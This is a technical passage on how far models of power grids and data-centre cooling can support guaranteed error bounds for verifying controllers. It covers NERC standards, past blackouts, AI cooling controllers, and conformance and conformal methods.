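NERC also found that about two-thirds of protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability, so plants could disconnect when their equipment could have kept running. About 20% of plants had an artificially low limit on reactive power. NERC (2023) reported an earlier survey that found about 5,200 MW of plants with protection settings inside the "no trip zone", the range of conditions in which a plant should stay connected. Only 7% of owners had submitted both a generic and a manufacturer-specific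 model, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date*.

### What the standards require

Voluntary advice had not solved these problems. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) says that plant owners were not following the recommendations in NERC's guidelines. The US energy regulator FERC had already issued Order 901, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (October 2023), which called for new mandatory standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance.

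FERC approved the main modelling standards on 19 February 2026. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) describes three that matter most here:

- MOD-032-2 sets out how planners obtain the data they need to build models of the grid, including data on inverter-based resources.
- MOD-026-2 requires owners to supply dynamic models that represent the equipment in service, with checks on both settings and behaviour. Owners of larger inverter-based plants must also supply EMT models, with some exceptions for older plants.
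- MOD-033-3 requires planners to compare their models with the actual grid at least once every 24 months. They must check both steady power flows and the response to a local disturbance.

In these standards, "model verification" means checking a model's structure and settings against the equipment's documentation, which is much weaker than proving something about a controller. According to NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025), planners validate a model by recreating a recorded disturbance and comparing the simulated power and voltage at each plant with the recordings. If they find a problem, they can require the owner to correct the model.

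MOD-026-2 lets the owner of an older plant omit the EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six US grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected that without these models they could not accurately assess grids with many inverters. NERC replied that owners would have to deliberately stress their plants to build new models, which could endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic EMT models with settings from similar plants. FERC sided with NERC and expects the exception to have a limited effect. A generic model may be reasonable for a planning study, but one with settings from another plant cannot support a guarantee about how a specific plant will behave.

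The standards should improve the evidence considerably, but they will not by themselves produce a model whose error is bounded under every condition, because validation under FERC's definition assesses only how closely a simulation matches measurements. A plant's software could also change between checks, although owners must report changes to their models. Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026) described the standards on planning and operational studies as still in progress.

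### Which predictions could support a guarantee

Steady flows on transmission lines are the best candidate for a guarantee, because their equations are well established and operators check the calculated flows against measurements every few minutes. It looks realistic to guarantee that a line will stay within its rating for the next few minutes, even after any single outage on a list, if the guarantee includes a margin for measurement errors and changes in demand. It would have to assume that the record of open and closed switches is correct and that no other equipment disconnects. The 1996 blackout began with flows that a power-flow model can calculate, but relay and generator failures then disconnected other equipment.

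Engineers can also predict the grid's average frequency well when they know how much power it has lost, how much inertia it has and how quickly its reserves respond. The 1996 error was large, but correcting the modelled response of steam turbines removed most of it. Predicting how much power the grid will lose is much harder. If Great Britain lost a 1,400 MW cable, 1,100 MW of solar output might disconnect too, about as much as disconnected near Odessa in 2021. At NESO's proposed minimum inertia, the frequency would then start falling at 0.61 Hz per second, compared with 0.34 Hz per second for the cable alone. Without any response, it would fall below 49.5 Hz in about 0.8 seconds, before batteries have to reach full output. Extra disconnections of this kind contributed to the British power cut of August 2019. A frequency guarantee is therefore plausible only if it specifies the total power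 lost rather than just the initial fault.

Local voltage is less predictable. Power-flow models estimate steady voltage well near reliable meters, so a guarantee might be possible for one well-metered site in normal operation. During a disturbance, voltage depends on how much reactive power many nearby plants supply or absorb, which depends on their settings. The standard model in 1996 missed the fall in voltage altogether. Today's interconnection models can't support a guarantee about voltage across a region after a fault, because match rates for the voltage settings of inverter-based plants are as low as 27%.

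Protection and inverter behaviour are the weakest part of today's models. A small error in a threshold can change whether a simulated plant keeps running or disconnects, so a model that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong in one event. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model that engineers have checked against the installed software and tested under severe faults could support a narrow claim about one plant, but nobody has comparable evidence for every plant on a large grid.

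In normal conditions, total demand is fairly predictable a few minutes ahead, but its response to a fault is not. Air conditioners may stall when the voltage dips, and large data centres may switch to backup supplies. Planners rarely know exactly which motors and computers are running at a given moment. After the 1996 event, the engineers chose a mixture of loads that fitted the recordings, but a guarantee would need limits on that mixture beforehand.

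## How accurate data-centre models are

The owner of a data centre needs to predict how hot its servers will get, and the grid operator needs to predict how much power the site will draw, especially in the seconds after a fault. Engineers have modelled heat in buildings for decades. Grid planners have less experience modelling the power that data centres draw, and sites in Virginia have surprised them three times since July 2024.

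### Models of heat and airflow

Racks of servers usually stand in rows. They draw cool air from a *cold aisle* in front and blow hot air into another aisle behind, and operators set their main temperature limit for the air in the cold aisle. The simplest model ignores the aisles and treats the hall as one zone with a single temperature $T$:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - \dot m c\,(T - T_s) + K\,(T_o - T)$$

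$P$ is the heat from the servers. Each second, $\dot m$ kilograms of cool air arrive at temperature $T_s$, and $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by 1°C. The last term is the heat that leaks through the walls, which depends on the outdoor temperature $T_o$. $C$ is the heat needed to warm the whole hall by 1°C. A laptop can solve this equation in a fraction of a second.

Building simulators link many such equations, one for each room or row of racks, and add models of the fans, valves and control software. Meta (2022) built one from physical principles and tested it on a winter storm in Texas, when the outdoor temperature fell to −19°C. Its engineers entered the conditions at the start of the storm, then for the next 15 days gave the simulator only the outdoor weather, the server load and two set-points (target values for the control system). The average error in the temperature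 of the air supplied to the servers was 0.3°C, compared with 0.7°C on 24 random dates in 2021. Meta says simulators of this kind produce results quickly, but gives no exact running time.

These results are good, but they are averages. Meta's errors during the storm followed a normal distribution, so about one in 20 would have exceeded 0.7°C. If the errors on the random dates were also normally distributed, about one in 20 would have exceeded 1.8°C. The storm was also an easier test than it might seem, because the control system held the supply air near its target throughout. A model that always predicted the target might have done quite well. And because the cooling kept working, the test is little evidence of how the simulator would perform if the cooling failed.

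Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the air into many small cells and calculates the flow and temperature in each. It can show hot exhaust leaking over the top of a rack, which a one-zone model cannot. A detailed run can take hours, which is too long for a controller that acts every few minutes. The extra detail doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to *Kalibre* (2020), which presents a method for calibrating these models, rough estimates of the airflow through each server can make the temperature predictions of a large hall much worse. The method adjusts the estimates until the model agrees with the hall's sensors. It can't check the predictions between sensors, where there could be a hot spot.

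Engineers can also learn a model from operating data. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used a linear one for a large server floor:

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1]$$

Here $x$ contains temperatures and air pressures, $u$ contains fan speeds and valve positions, and $d$ contains the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ come from the data. Each step lasts 30 seconds, and the software could plan a whole sequence of actions well within that time. In 86% of the readings, the temperature was within 0.25°C of its target and the pressure was also close to its target. This figure measures how well the software controlled the room rather than how well the model predicted the room's behaviour. The software can control a room well even with a mediocre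 model because it corrects its plan every 30 seconds, but a verifier depends on the model's predictions.

The choice of data matters more than the amount. Lazic and colleagues trained a model on three hours of data, collected while they changed the fans and valves at random within a safe range. They also trained a model on a week of ordinary operation, 56 times as much data, but the resulting controller cost more to run and held its targets less often.

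Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report a worse version of this problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks on records from conventional controllers, but many of the recorded commands never changed, so a network could predict the records well without using the commands at all. Such a network is useless for choosing commands, and its low prediction error makes the fault hard to notice. The researchers found it by changing one set-point at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. A model that fits years of a plant's history may therefore still be wrong about how the plant would respond to a new controller.

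Researchers disagree about whether simulators are good enough to train a controller. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that simulators are hard to calibrate and always differ greatly from reality. Meta's simulation errors suggest that this is too pessimistic for the air entering a hall. However, Zhan and colleagues needed temperatures at many points inside a room with several cooling units, which are harder to simulate.

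### When the cooling stops

A hypothetical hall contains 1 MW of servers and 4,000 cubic metres of air. Warming that air by 1°C takes about 4.8 megajoules (MJ). The air is at 24°C when the cooling fails, and the limit is 30°C, the top of the range at most of Meta's existing data centres according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Ignoring the small leak through the walls, the time until the air reaches the limit is

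$$t = \frac{C\,(T_{max} - T_0)}{P} = \frac{4.8 \times 6}{1} \approx 29 \text{ seconds}$$

The servers and racks also absorb heat. The metal in 200 racks of 500 kilograms each would add about 50 MJ per degree, raising the time to five and a half minutes. That figure assumes the metal warms as fast as the air, but it warms more slowly, so the true time lies between the two figures, which differ by a factor of 11. The right value of $C$ is uncertain until someone switches off the cooling and measures how fast the hall warms.

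The one-zone model also leaves out temperature differences within the hall. If the air entering one rack is already 3°C warmer than the average, that rack reaches the limit in half the time.

In the earlier backup controller example, the air warmed by at most 0.5°C a minute because the cooling was still running. Here it warms by 1 to 12°C a minute. A controller that acts every five minutes, like Google's or the one from Luo and colleagues, might not act even once before the air reaches the limit. Equipment that responds without the controller therefore has to protect the hall. For example, a tank of 10 cubic metres of chilled water that can warm by 10°C would absorb the hall's heat for seven minutes, provided the pumps and fans have backup power. Servers can also cut their own load, and halving it doubles the time available. A proof about the AI's choice of set-points would not cover any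 of this equipment.

### AI controllers in service

Google's AI at first only recommended settings to data-centre operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that predicted a data centre's energy efficiency under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the data centre within operating limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google later let the AI send commands itself, because operators found it too laborious to carry out the recommendations by hand.

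Later projects trained their controllers in different ways. Meta starts from real past conditions, tries many airflow settings in its simulator and trains the controller on the best ones. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs entirely on operating records. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues run a simulation alongside the real plant, test several candidate controllers in it, and have an expert check the choice.

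| Project | What the AI controls | Field test | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Nothing directly; it recommends settings | A live Google data centre | 40% of cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Cooling plant, every 5 minutes | Several Google data centres, over months | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and water valves, every 30 seconds | About a day for each version | About 9% of server-floor cooling costs |
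| Luo and colleagues | Chillers, pumps and cooling towers, every 5 minutes | Three months at each of two commercial sites | 9% and 13% of energy |
| Meta | Supply airflow | One region, from 2021 | 20% of fan energy and 4% of water |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and water valves | 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre | 14–21% of cooling energy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cooling system | Case studies at a real data centre | Up to 4.09% of energy |

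The percentages are not directly comparable. If fans used a quarter of a site's cooling energy, Meta's 20% saving on fans would cut total cooling energy by 5%. Weather and server load also affect energy use, so the measured saving depends on how the AI is compared with the old controller. Luo and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They alternated daily between the AI and a conventional controller, discarded two hours of data after each handover, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. They had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

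Google's larger figures come from company posts with much less detail. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% claim has been criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) because it lacks a public primary source. The evidence that AI can save cooling energy is strong, but savings of around 10% are better supported than savings of 40%.

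### Which limits the controllers enforced

Luo and colleagues separated limits on commands from limits on their consequences. Their controller had to obey 59 limits on commands, such as the range of a set-point, and the software could guarantee these by never considering a command outside them. Another 24 limits applied to future sensor readings. For those, the controller kept a command $a$ only if

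$$\mu(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma(s,a) \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of several neural networks for the reading after command $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma$ is the spread of their predictions, $\alpha$ sets how cautious to be, and $u$ is the limit. The rule works if the predictions are right. Networks that learn from the same records can agree and still all be wrong, so a small $\sigma$ doesn't prove that the true reading will be below $u$. In the field, the AI broke these limits occasionally, about as often as the conventional controller did.

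The managers of the two sites also struggled to list every limit in advance, though they could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable. Some of the limits they chose were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations of limits left no permitted command. These difficulties weaken the premise that engineers can readily define "safe" as a set of numbers, even for a building with one manager and familiar equipment.

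Google's system checks each command twice, once in the cloud and once in the data centre's own control system, which has separate limits. It discards commands whose effects it cannot predict confidently, and it hands control back to conventional rules if it breaks a limit or an operator intervenes. Google also restricted it to a narrower range than necessary, which reduced the savings.

Elsewhere, the temperature limit was part of what the AI tried to optimise. Lazic and colleagues put firm limits on fan speeds, valve positions and how fast either could change, but temperature entered only as a cost that grew with the distance from its target. Zhan and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the controller's reward for each cold-aisle sensor, proportional to

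$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,T - \rho}\right)$$

where $T$ is the sensor's temperature and $\rho$ is the limit. The penalty is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above. It rises smoothly, so in principle a large enough energy saving could outweigh a small violation. Correcting the AI's commands after it has chosen them seems to work better. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a method of this kind, combined with training on examples, caused far fewer temperature violations than penalties did.

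The guarantees in these projects cover only commands, and the evidence about temperature comes from experience. Zhan and colleagues report no violations in 2,000 hours. If each hour were an independent trial under typical conditions, they could be 95% confident that violations occur in less than 0.15% of hours, or up to about 13 hours a year. Zhang and colleagues also analyse safety theoretically, but their analysis assumes the simulation is accurate. No one has published a proof that covers the temperature in one of these halls and states a limit on the model's error.

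A more gradual route to direct control would provide better evidence. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes first running a new controller in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and the operators record its commands without carrying them out. The controller would then run a small, non-critical part of the site under supervision. Shadow mode shows what the controller would have done but not how the plant would have responded, so it cannot replace a test of the model.

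### Data centres that left the grid

The July 2024 event in Virginia began with a failed lightning arrestor on a 230-kilovolt line. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic switches at both ends of the line repeatedly reconnected it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as intended, but each time the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

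Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. In the most common designs, batteries take over within milliseconds and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Other sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to reconnect those sites to the grid by hand. Some sites also count the dips and typically move to backup power after three in a minute, staying there until someone reconnects them.

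In Virginia, the third voltage dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW of load lost that evening disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Grid frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage.

The counting rule would be easy to model, because a program needs only to track the times of recent dips and set the site's load to zero after the third. But most models of electrical demand calculate the load from the present voltage and frequency, so they would treat the third dip like the first. Planners could not have predicted the loss without knowing that the rule existed and which sites used it.

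A second loss followed in February 2025. PJM, the local grid operator, puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The largest so far came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure disconnected another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the grid voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, but operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

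PJM's preliminary account describes only one fault, so a model could have missed the first drop even if engineers had added the counting rule after 2024. The second drop resembles the rising-voltage cascade in the Iberian blackout. The second drop also means a planner cannot model each data centre separately and add up the results, because when one site disconnects, the voltage at the next changes.

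### Models of servers and AI training as electrical loads

In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. Earlier responses had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads. NERC wants planners to use at least the PERC1 model, model cooling equipment separately, and collect each site's backup-power settings, relay thresholds and reconnection times. PERC1 represents electronic equipment that stops drawing power during a disturbance and later reconnects. NERC also wants recorders at the sites, tests with the computers installed and running, and a comparison of each model with the facility as built.

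NERC considers PERC1 able to represent much of the behaviour that planners can study with positive-sequence models, but this describes the model's scope rather than its accuracy. Even a perfect model needs the right thresholds for each site, and the poor match rates for solar and battery plants suggest that these will be hard to obtain. The alert goes to grid companies rather than data centres, and there is no penalty for failing to act on it.

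NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) sets a target of December for adopting the first binding standard, and FERC has since ordered NERC to submit the first phase of the rules by the end of the year. NERC's draft criteria would cover sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts or more and have over 1 MW of computing equipment. According to PJM, this phase won't specify which dips in voltage or frequency a data centre must withstand. Those requirements should follow in 2027. NERC's modelling group is also working on a successor to PERC1.

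AI training is also difficult to model because thousands of processors calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall together. NERC has observed significant oscillations that occur within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. A hypothetical 200 MW cluster that drops to 60% power during each pause would swing by 80 MW every few seconds. The growing swings in the western grid in 1996 took four to five seconds each, and a load that varies at a similar rate could make such swings larger. NERC asks planners to collect each site's maximum rate of change in megawatts per minute, but that figure alone is not enough to model a load that rises and falls many times a minute. A useful model would need the size and timing of the swings, and both can change when the owner starts a new training job.

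### How data centres compare with grids

A cooling plant is much easier to model than a national grid. Google's controller reads thousands of sensors in one data centre, and the owner can add more wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. The owner can also experiment. Lazic and colleagues varied the fans and valves on a server floor at random for three hours to improve their model, which no grid operator would do with the output of its power stations.

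However, a model can become outdated as the data centre changes. Luo and colleagues found that dirt and mineral deposits reduced the chillers' performance over months or years, and that cleaning restored it at once. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. During the experiments, engineers also made several changes to the software that carried out the AI's commands. Servers are also added and removed, and in a data centre that rents out space, the tenants may own them and decide what they run. NERC recommends a new study when a site grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

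The field evidence also comes mostly from air-cooled data centres. New data centres for AI often bring liquid directly to the chips, and *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) observes that studies of physics-guided learning rarely model those liquid loops in detail. A model's low error in an air-cooled hall is little evidence of how well it would predict how quickly a liquid-cooled chip overheats when a pump stops.

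The average air temperature in a well-metered hall over the next few minutes is the best candidate for a guarantee, as long as the cooling works and the servers' power stays within a stated range. The temperature at the hottest server is harder to bound because it depends on local airflow that sensors may miss. A data centre's owner could collect the evidence for both temperatures without outside help. To guarantee what happens on the grid when the voltage dips, the grid operator would need verified settings from every large data centre in the area and an up-to-date record of what their computers are doing.

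## Turning a simulation into a model with guaranteed error limits

Meta's cooling simulator had an average error of 0.3°C during the Texas winter storm, but a verifier can't use an average. If the simulator predicts 24.0°C and the air could be 24.9°C, the proof has to cover 24.9°C too. A verifier therefore needs a model that gives a range containing every value the real system could produce.

Engineers can build such a model by adding a set of possible errors to the simulator's equations. An ordinary simulator uses $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where the state $x$ and the controller's action $u$ determine exactly how the state changes. The set-valued version is

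$$\dot x \in f(x,u) + W$$

The rate of change can now be $f(x,u)$ plus any error in the set $W$, and the error can vary over time. The verifier must show that the controller is safe for every sequence of errors. $W$ must contain every difference between the simulator and the real system, whether from a wrong setting, a random disturbance or a mechanism the engineers left out. If it does, the model is a sound over-approximation, and a safety proof for the model also holds for the real system.

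### Too wide or too narrow

Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1.8 GW of supply. Batteries start to respond after a delay of $d$ seconds, then raise their output steadily to 1.8 GW over one second. (Motors draw slightly less power as the frequency falls, an effect known as load damping, which this example ignores.) Until the batteries catch up, the missing energy comes from the grid's spinning machines. They supply 1.8 GW for $d$ seconds and half as much on average during the next second, which adds up to $1.8 \times (d + 0.5)$ gigawatt-seconds (GW·s). If the machines hold $E$ GW·s at the start, the frequency drops by

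$$\Delta f = \frac{50 \times 1.8 \times (d + 0.5)}{2E} \text{ Hz}$$

| Stored energy (GW·s) | Battery delay (s) | Extra loss at the outset | Frequency drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | None | 0.375 Hz |
| 100 | 0.5 | None | 0.45 Hz |
| 100 | 0.7 | None | 0.54 Hz |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.35 GW | 0.58 Hz after 1.5 s, and still growing |

If the limit is 0.5 Hz, a simulator that assumes 100 GW·s and a delay of 0.5 seconds shows the grid staying within it by 0.05 Hz. If the batteries start 0.2 seconds later than assumed, the frequency deviation exceeds the limit. The extra loss in the last row is worse, because the batteries replace only 1.8 of the missing 2.15 GW, and the frequency keeps falling by almost 0.09 Hz per second until something else responds.

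A set-valued model would use ranges instead, such as 100 to 120 GW·s for the stored energy and 0.5 to 0.7 seconds for the delay. The drop is largest with the least energy and the longest delay, so the verifier needs to check only that combination. It gives a drop of 0.54 Hz, and the grid fails the check. The operator could pay for more inertia, since 108 GW·s would be enough. The grid would also pass if engineers could show that the batteries' delay never exceeds 0.6 seconds, because the largest drop would then be 0.495 Hz.

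Allowing for larger errors requires more batteries and stored energy. To allow for the extra 0.35 GW as well as the 0.7-second delay, the operator would need 2.15 GW of batteries and 129 GW·s of stored energy, which is more than the 120 GW·s minimum that NESO has proposed to lower. Very cautious engineers might allow for a two-second delay and an extra loss of 1.5 GW. The grid would then need about 413 GW·s, roughly twice what Great Britain had on the afternoon of its power cut in August 2019. No battery controller could pass verification against that model, so it would be useless. Controllers pass easily if the model fixes the delay at 0.5 seconds, but the guarantee is false if the batteries can take longer to respond.

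The way engineers represent an error also affects how large a frequency drop the model allows. Batteries that start 0.2 seconds late deliver up to 0.36 GW less than the simulator predicts for about a second, which is an error of 0.09 Hz per second. If engineers added errors of up to that size to $W$, the model would allow the same error at every moment, as if the batteries never caught up, and the possible drop after ten seconds would be 1.35 Hz. Using a range for $d$ instead gives 0.54 Hz, because the model still includes the late batteries' eventual response. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) allows uncertainty in physically meaningful places like this, and recommends some general error terms as well.

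### Where the limits come from

Physical limits provide the strongest evidence. A cable that carries 1,400 MW can't cause a direct loss of more than 1,400 MW, and an inverter can't deliver more current than its hardware allows. Such limits can prove that $W$ is wide enough if the engineers have listed all the equipment. But they are often too wide to be useful. For example, they can't rule out all the solar power disconnecting after a fault.

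Engineers can get narrower limits by measuring parameters such as the battery delay and giving each one a range. These limits are guaranteed to hold only if every parameter stays within its range and the equations have the right form. For example, wider ranges for the generators' settings would not have corrected the 1996 model of the western American grid, because the model also misrepresented a direct-current link.

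Conformance testing starts from recordings of the real system. A model is *reachset-conformant* if its reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce, at every time step and in every possible test. Engineers look for the smallest $W$ for which the reachable set contains all the recorded runs. A single recording outside the set disproves conformance, but *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that a finite number of recordings cannot prove it.

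Recordings can support a statistical guarantee, however. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, assume that the recorded runs and the next run are independent samples from the same conditions. If engineers have used $n$ runs to set $k$ adjustable sizes in $W$, the probability that the model contains the next run is, on average, at least

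$$1 - \frac{k}{n+1}$$

For a simulated pendulum with five adjustable sizes, 500 runs give more than 99.9999% confidence that the model will contain at least 95% of future runs. Raising 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. Nobody has that many recordings of major grid failures. With five adjustable sizes and ten recorded disturbances, the formula guarantees only that the model will contain an average of 55% of future disturbances.

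Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied this method to real equipment, a brake test bench. They built a set-valued model from six braking tests, and it also contained the results of two tests they had held back. This is encouraging, but the model has six uncertain quantities. Even if each needed only one adjustable size, six tests would guarantee an average coverage of just 14%. The researchers say a practically useful guarantee would need many more tests under more varied conditions.

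Reachset conformance is also too weak for some safety specifications. After certain large losses, British rules allow the frequency to stay outside the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz for up to 60 seconds. A model might have two possible runs, one with the frequency below 49.5 Hz for the first 40 seconds and the other with it below 49.5 Hz for the next 40, and both would satisfy the rule. If the real frequency stays below 49.5 Hz for all 80 seconds, it can match one of the two runs at every moment, so the model is reachset-conformant even though the grid breaks the rule. A time limit like this needs *trace conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce each complete run of the real grid. This is harder to achieve and usually makes $W$ larger.

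*Conformal prediction* is a simpler statistical method that works with any model, including a neural network. Engineers calculate the model's error in each past run, sort the errors by size, and use one of the largest as the limit. If the next run is *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning every ordering of the runs is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 past runs, the next run's error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the largest past error. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) ranks runs by their largest weighted error at any moment, so the limit covers a whole run instead of a single reading.

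With ten recorded disturbances, the largest error has a 91% chance of covering the error on the eleventh. Raising that to 99.99% would take 9,999 recordings. Even then, the limit could be right on ordinary days and wrong in every heatwave, because the guarantee is an average over all conditions. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that a conformal set can cover most runs without being close to the full reachable set. Such a set may leave out the behaviour that a safety proof needs to include.

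Installing an AI controller also changes the conditions, for example if it runs a battery closer to empty than people did. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses a correction for such changes. If no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, engineers can keep 95% coverage by using the 98th percentile of the old errors instead of the 95th. If the change could be larger than 5 points, no percentile is high enough. To use this correction, engineers would have to know the size of the change before the AI had controlled the battery.

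Another approach, used in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), is to assume that errors grow gradually as the system moves away from the conditions in the data. This assumption is reasonable for the temperature of a server hall but not for a protection relay, which acts suddenly at a threshold.

Only physical limits and well-justified parameter ranges can support a proof that $W$ contains every error. Conformance testing and conformal prediction give a probability that $W$ contains the error, which holds only while future conditions resemble the recorded ones. These two methods are much better suited to a cooling plant, where engineers can record hundreds of ordinary runs, than to a national grid facing a rare failure.

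### The power cut of 9 August 2019

The British power cut of August 2019 shows what happens when a good model of the grid's response covers too narrow a range of possible generation losses. At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection systems cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as intended, but the grid then lost generation in several steps. These figures come from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the grid's operator before NESO.

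| What disconnected or cut its output | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Small local generators, after the lightning strike | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small local generators, because the frequency fell quickly | 350 | 1,481 |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |
| Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |

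The frequency fell to 49.1 Hz after the first four losses and had begun to recover when the first gas turbine disconnected. It then fell to 48.8 Hz, where relays cut off 931 MW of demand and about 1.1 million customers. Under its reserve rule, ESO had held enough to cover the loss of the largest single source of supply, which was 1,000 MW at the time. In slides about the power cut, Bialek (2019) notes that the rule included no margin for further losses that the first might cause.

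Within that limit, ESO's model seems to have been accurate. ESO simulated a 1,000 MW loss for the same afternoon, using the response that providers had delivered, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. A real event on 1 July supports this result. Under similar conditions, a cable from Belgium failed while carrying 1,000 MW, and the frequency also stayed above 49.5 Hz. A proof that the grid could survive a 1,000 MW loss might therefore have been correct on 9 August, but it would not have prevented the power cut, because the real loss was outside its assumptions.

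The additional 350 MW came from relays that disconnect local generators when the frequency changes by 0.125 Hz per second or more. The grid had 210 GW·s of stored energy, so a loss of 1,000 MW would have started the frequency falling at an average of 0.119 Hz per second, just below the threshold. The first 1,131 MW lost made it fall at 0.135 Hz per second, just above the threshold. A model that treated the local generators as a fixed supply would have been right for a 1,000 MW loss but wrong by 350 MW for the 1,131 MW loss. The extra loss in the frequency example is also 350 MW, but that grid has less than half as much stored energy, so the same error would have a larger effect on the frequency.

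ESO later reproduced the recorded frequency closely in a simulation, but only after adding a net loss of 200 MW at 49 Hz. ESO had not expected protection to operate at that frequency and had never seen it do so. It worked out the size of the loss from the same recording, so the close match is weak evidence that the simulation included the right losses.

Later estimates support this doubt. ESO's running total included 500 MW from small local generators, or 700 MW with the net loss at 49 Hz. The energy regulator later estimated that between 1,300 and 1,500 MW of local generation was lost across the whole event, according to Current News' *Blackout investigation what went wrong at Hornsea One and Little Barford*. Some of the difference may reflect timing, or demand that disconnected along with the generators. Even so, engineers who had set $W$ from ESO's first estimate would probably have made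 it much too narrow.

ESO also had little information about these generators. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) reports that about 2 GW of wind power and 2 GW of solar power were running on local networks where ESO could not see them. Ofgem concluded that the grid could have lost as much as 1,600 MW from a single fault once local generators disconnected, more than its reserve could cover. According to Utility Week, Ofgem said ESO's methods for estimating such losses "do not appear sufficiently robust".

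Data recorded before a system changes may no longer describe it. At the Hornsea wind farm, an electrical resonance made the turbine controllers react wrongly to the lightning strike, at a time when some of the site's equipment was out of service and its internal network was weak. The owner then updated the turbines' software, which made the grid safer but left the earlier recordings out of date. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues advise engineers to enlarge $W$ by judgement and repeat the safety check after such a change, but the statistical guarantee returns only when the engineers have enough new measurements.

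### Joining models of separate regions

A national grid is too large to verify in one piece, so engineers would like to verify each region separately and combine the results. In *assume-guarantee* reasoning, each region has a contract that assumes conditions at its borders stay within stated limits and guarantees that its effect on its neighbours then stays within other limits. The whole grid is safe if each region's guarantee satisfies the assumptions of its neighbours.

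The north is safe only if the south is, and vice versa. To avoid circular reasoning, the proof shows that if both regions have kept their contracts so far, both will also keep them in the next time step. If they start within their limits, they will therefore always keep their contracts.

Whether suitable contracts exist depends on how strongly the regions affect each other. For example, if local events can shift the voltage at each side of a border by up to 0.5%, and each region also passes on 40% of any shift on the other side, a limit of 1% works because 0.5% plus 40% of 1% is 0.9%. If each region passes on 60%, the total is 1.1%, so the limit has to rise to 1.25%. If each passes on 100% or more, no limit works. Separate contracts are therefore least likely to work in a rising-voltage cascade like the Iberian blackout.

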